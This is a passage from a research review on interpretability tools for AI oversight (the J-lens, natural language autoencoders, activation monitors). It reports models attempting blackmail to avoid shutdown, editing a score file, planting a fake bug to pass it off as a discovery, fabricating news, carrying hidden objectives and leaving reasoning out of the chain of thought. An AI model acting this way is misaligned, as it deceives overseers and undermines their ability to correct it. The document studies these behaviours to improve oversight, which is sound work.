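Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying a layer's activations by the matrix J_ℓ estimates what they would contribute to the last layer in a typical text. The model's output step then turns this estimate into a score for every word. The activations would usually make the model more likely to output the highest-scoring words, at this position or a later one, even if it never outputs them in this text.

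Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared among the top words in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions, and the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. The model therefore uses these patterns as variables, and several of its computations can read the same one.

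Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns for all these words the *J-space* and compare it to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information widely available. The J-space's value for oversight doesn't depend on that comparison, as Neel Nanda points out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which includes his independent replication of some results on an open model. He distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens firmly in the first group. It can show that "spider" comes between the question and the answer, but it reveals little about how the model computed it.

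### Testing a model that recognises the test

The J-lens has helped most clearly with models that recognise when they are being tested. Gurnee and colleagues used a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. If the runs were independent, a tester could be 95% confident that the true blackmail rate in this scenario was below 1.7%.

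The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" near the start of the prompt, and "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction. With these removed, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. Its good behaviour therefore seems to depend partly, but not mainly, on recognising the test.

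Nanda considers this experiment less reliable than those on single-step answers. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what it writes early in its reasoning affects the rest. The intervention might therefore work by changing the model's words rather than a belief about its situation. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the model never attempted blackmail in the original runs, even in the about 52 where it didn't mention a test. At a rate of 7%, roughly four of those should have ended in blackmail.

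Even with this doubt, the experiment revealed a possible behaviour that had not appeared in 180 ordinary runs of the scenario. Testers knew which variable to change and did not need to know how the model recognises a test. But the result describes an altered model, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the unaltered model would attempt blackmail if it believed the scenario was real.

### Audits before release and investigations afterwards

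The *system card* for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests published by its developer, discusses a case in which an AI auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic. The model left them out and reported different, made-up news instead. From the transcript alone, this looks like dishonesty. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it took them for an attempt to manipulate it. This explains why the model ignored the results, but it doesn't excuse inventing other news.

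Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to cases from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as the model typed the false figures. In another, the model failed to find a fault in some software, decided to insert one, and planned to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word that suggested deception.

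An auditor who reads these transcripts carefully can already see that the model falsified its work. The J-lens adds evidence that the model represented its action as deceptive while carrying it out, which helps distinguish a deliberate act from a mistake. Developers might address a mistake with better instructions, but a deliberate act suggests a problem with the goals the model has learned.

The meaning of a J-lens word depends heavily on the case. "Fake" referred to the whole situation in the blackmail scenario, to the search results in the Opus 4.5 case, and to the model's own work in the Opus 4.6 audit. A monitor that flagged every "fake" would treat a model that had recognised an attack like one that was committing fraud. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens lists concepts without showing how the model combines them. An auditor has to read the transcript or find out how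 the model uses the concept to tell whose deception the word refers to.

Anthropic's interpretability team also investigates incidents in real use, which Nanda calls *model forensics* and divides into generating hypotheses and validating them. He thinks the J-lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. He expects many false positives and wouldn't be surprised if the method didn't help in a particular investigation, but he says this is true of basically every interpretability technique. He wants to use it to audit Google's Gemini models and predicts that it will be moderately useful.

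The J-lens can suggest a hypothesis that leads to a better behavioural test. If a model deletes a file and "hiding" appears among the lens's top words, an investigator can repeat the task with a file that nobody would want to hide and see whether the model deletes it again. The internal evidence saves time by suggesting what to test, and the model's behaviour then provides most of the support for the explanation.

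### Signals from planted faults

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden objective. Just before the model began to answer, "reward" and "bias" were often among the J-lens's top 25 words, even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The *logit lens*, an older method that applies the model's output step to earlier layers without the averaged matrix, found neither word in the model with the hidden objective.

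The signal appeared on ordinary questions, so an auditor wouldn't have to guess which topic triggers the behaviour. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective when they chose to count these two words. An auditor who didn't know it would see the words listed alongside "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have to realise that they mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator had trouble with this step.

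A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues could examine the model after each stage of its training. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared at the start of its answers to ordinary programming requests, while a comparison model showed essentially none. The words were already common after the first stage, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. The signal may therefore partly reflect the content of a model's training documents, and an overseer can't assume that it measures how likely the model is to cheat.

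The same test illustrates how hard it is to show that a model has no fault. On requests unrelated to programming, the J-lens showed no sign of deception at any stage, so an auditor who tried only those requests would have missed the model's cheating on programming tasks. The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in it, Claude named the wrong language but continued a Spanish text in perfect Spanish, because it writes fluently without using that variable. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way if the model has practised it enough.

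They also used the theory to improve a model's behaviour. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Afterwards it was more honest in uninterrupted tasks. On a test where a model must report on work containing a fabricated bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in the J-space, and removing the patterns for such words raised the dishonesty score to 0.22. The variables thus explain why the training worked. Nanda likes the technique but thinks other theories of how language models work could also have suggested it.

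### Descriptions in plain English

*Natural language autoencoders* describe activations in whole sentences, which can express relations that a list of words cannot. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people have recently used them to explain why a frontier model behaved as it did. The method uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) turns a list of activations h into a written description, and the reconstructor (AR) tries to reproduce h from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match, measured by cos(AR(AV(h)), h), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

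The method needs no labeled activations and produces descriptions in fluent English. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the method's inventors themselves warn that its training goal does not force the descriptions to be faithful. The reconstructor needs only enough information to tell one set of activations from another. For example, the description "a letter from a bank in Leeds refusing a loan to a baker" would pick out the right letter from thousands even if the bank had granted the loan.

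*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this problem by having a scoring model compare the true account of the activations with eight others for each of 40 conversations. When the other accounts described different conversations, the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could therefore trust that such an account describes the right conversation, but could put little trust in any single claim. An investigation may depend on a single claim, such as whether a model believed it had permission.

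Longer training doesn't reliably solve this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal knowledge that a model hasn't stated, and whether they show that a hint misled the model or that it fabricated something without saying so. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some later fell. They also raised scores on their auditing tests by giving the method activations from several layers and positions and by reducing its false claims.

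Describing every position in a long conversation takes a lot of computation, so auditors also have to choose where to look. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, examined 4.7 million descriptions from cases of concealment and attempts to manipulate a model through its input. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the positions was nearly as successful at producing a description about the threat as describing all of them. The best positions could usually be predicted from the structure of the conversation, without running the model. A description could be about the threat and still be wrong about how the model responded to it, so the finding is more useful for deciding where to look than for judging how the model responded.

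### When models write down less of their reasoning

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities partly because newer models can leave more of their reasoning out of the chain of thought. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers, but Claude wrote only the sentence. In another, they forced the beginning of Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option it disliked. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, so a monitor reading only the text would have seen no objection.

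Internal signals become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative, even if the signals don't improve. Suppose an activation monitor catches half of the harmful plans that a chain-of-thought monitor misses. If the chain-of-thought monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful plans, the activation monitor adds five. If the chain-of-thought monitor catches only 50, the activation monitor adds 25, but oversight is still worse overall because the two monitors together miss 25 plans instead of five.

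The J-lens may be a natural supplement to reading a model's text because it finds concepts that the model could put into words but doesn't. However, if the model's hidden reasoning used concepts with no short name, neither the text nor the J-lens would reveal them. Natural language autoencoders could in principle describe such concepts, but the overseer would have to accept more false claims. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see the two methods as complementary.

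### What overseers had to recover

Some of these methods found variables, others found only signals, and none recovered an algorithm.

| Evidence | What researchers recovered | What it added to behavioural testing |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' audit | The hidden objective, but no algorithm for it | Three of four teams succeeded, which doesn't isolate the effect of internal access |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, internal tools | Readable signals and features | 6.7 points on the easiest models, a loss on the models with the strongest training against confession |
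| Smith and colleagues, probe for harmful intent | A readable signal | A cheap monitor, not yet compared with one that reads the text |
| Gurnee and colleagues, blackmail scenario | A variable for recognising a test | Blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, after none in 180 ordinary runs |
| Gurnee and colleagues, audits before release | Readable signals | Evidence that the model knew it was deceiving |
| Gurnee and colleagues, planted faults | Readable signals | Warnings on ordinary prompts, for people who knew which words to count |
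| Natural language autoencoders | Readable descriptions | Leads for auditors, with individual claims they can't trust |

Most of the clearest measurements come from faults that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that these may be easier to find than faults that arise during ordinary training, because fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Their investigator always had to submit ten guesses, and every model had a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot show whether an auditor would correctly conclude that a model has no fault. None of these audits showed that a harmful mechanism was absent. Training a model against an internal signal can also make that signal unreliable.

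The gain in the blackmail scenario depended most clearly on understanding the model, because testers had to find a variable and change it. The other gains needed only a signal that was right often enough to direct someone's attention. Overseers can therefore use a model's internals to raise alarms, find leads or improve tests before anyone has reverse engineered the model.

This doesn't show that algorithms would be useless, because no auditor had one. An algorithm might solve several of the remaining problems, such as whether "fake" refers to the model's own work or someone else's, or whether a tendency to cheat will appear in a kind of task that nobody has tried. A fair comparison would plant a fault with a rare trigger, then give one group of auditors the best available signals and another group the same signals plus an account of the computation. If the second group predicted the trigger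 more often, the extra work of recovering an algorithm would have improved oversight.
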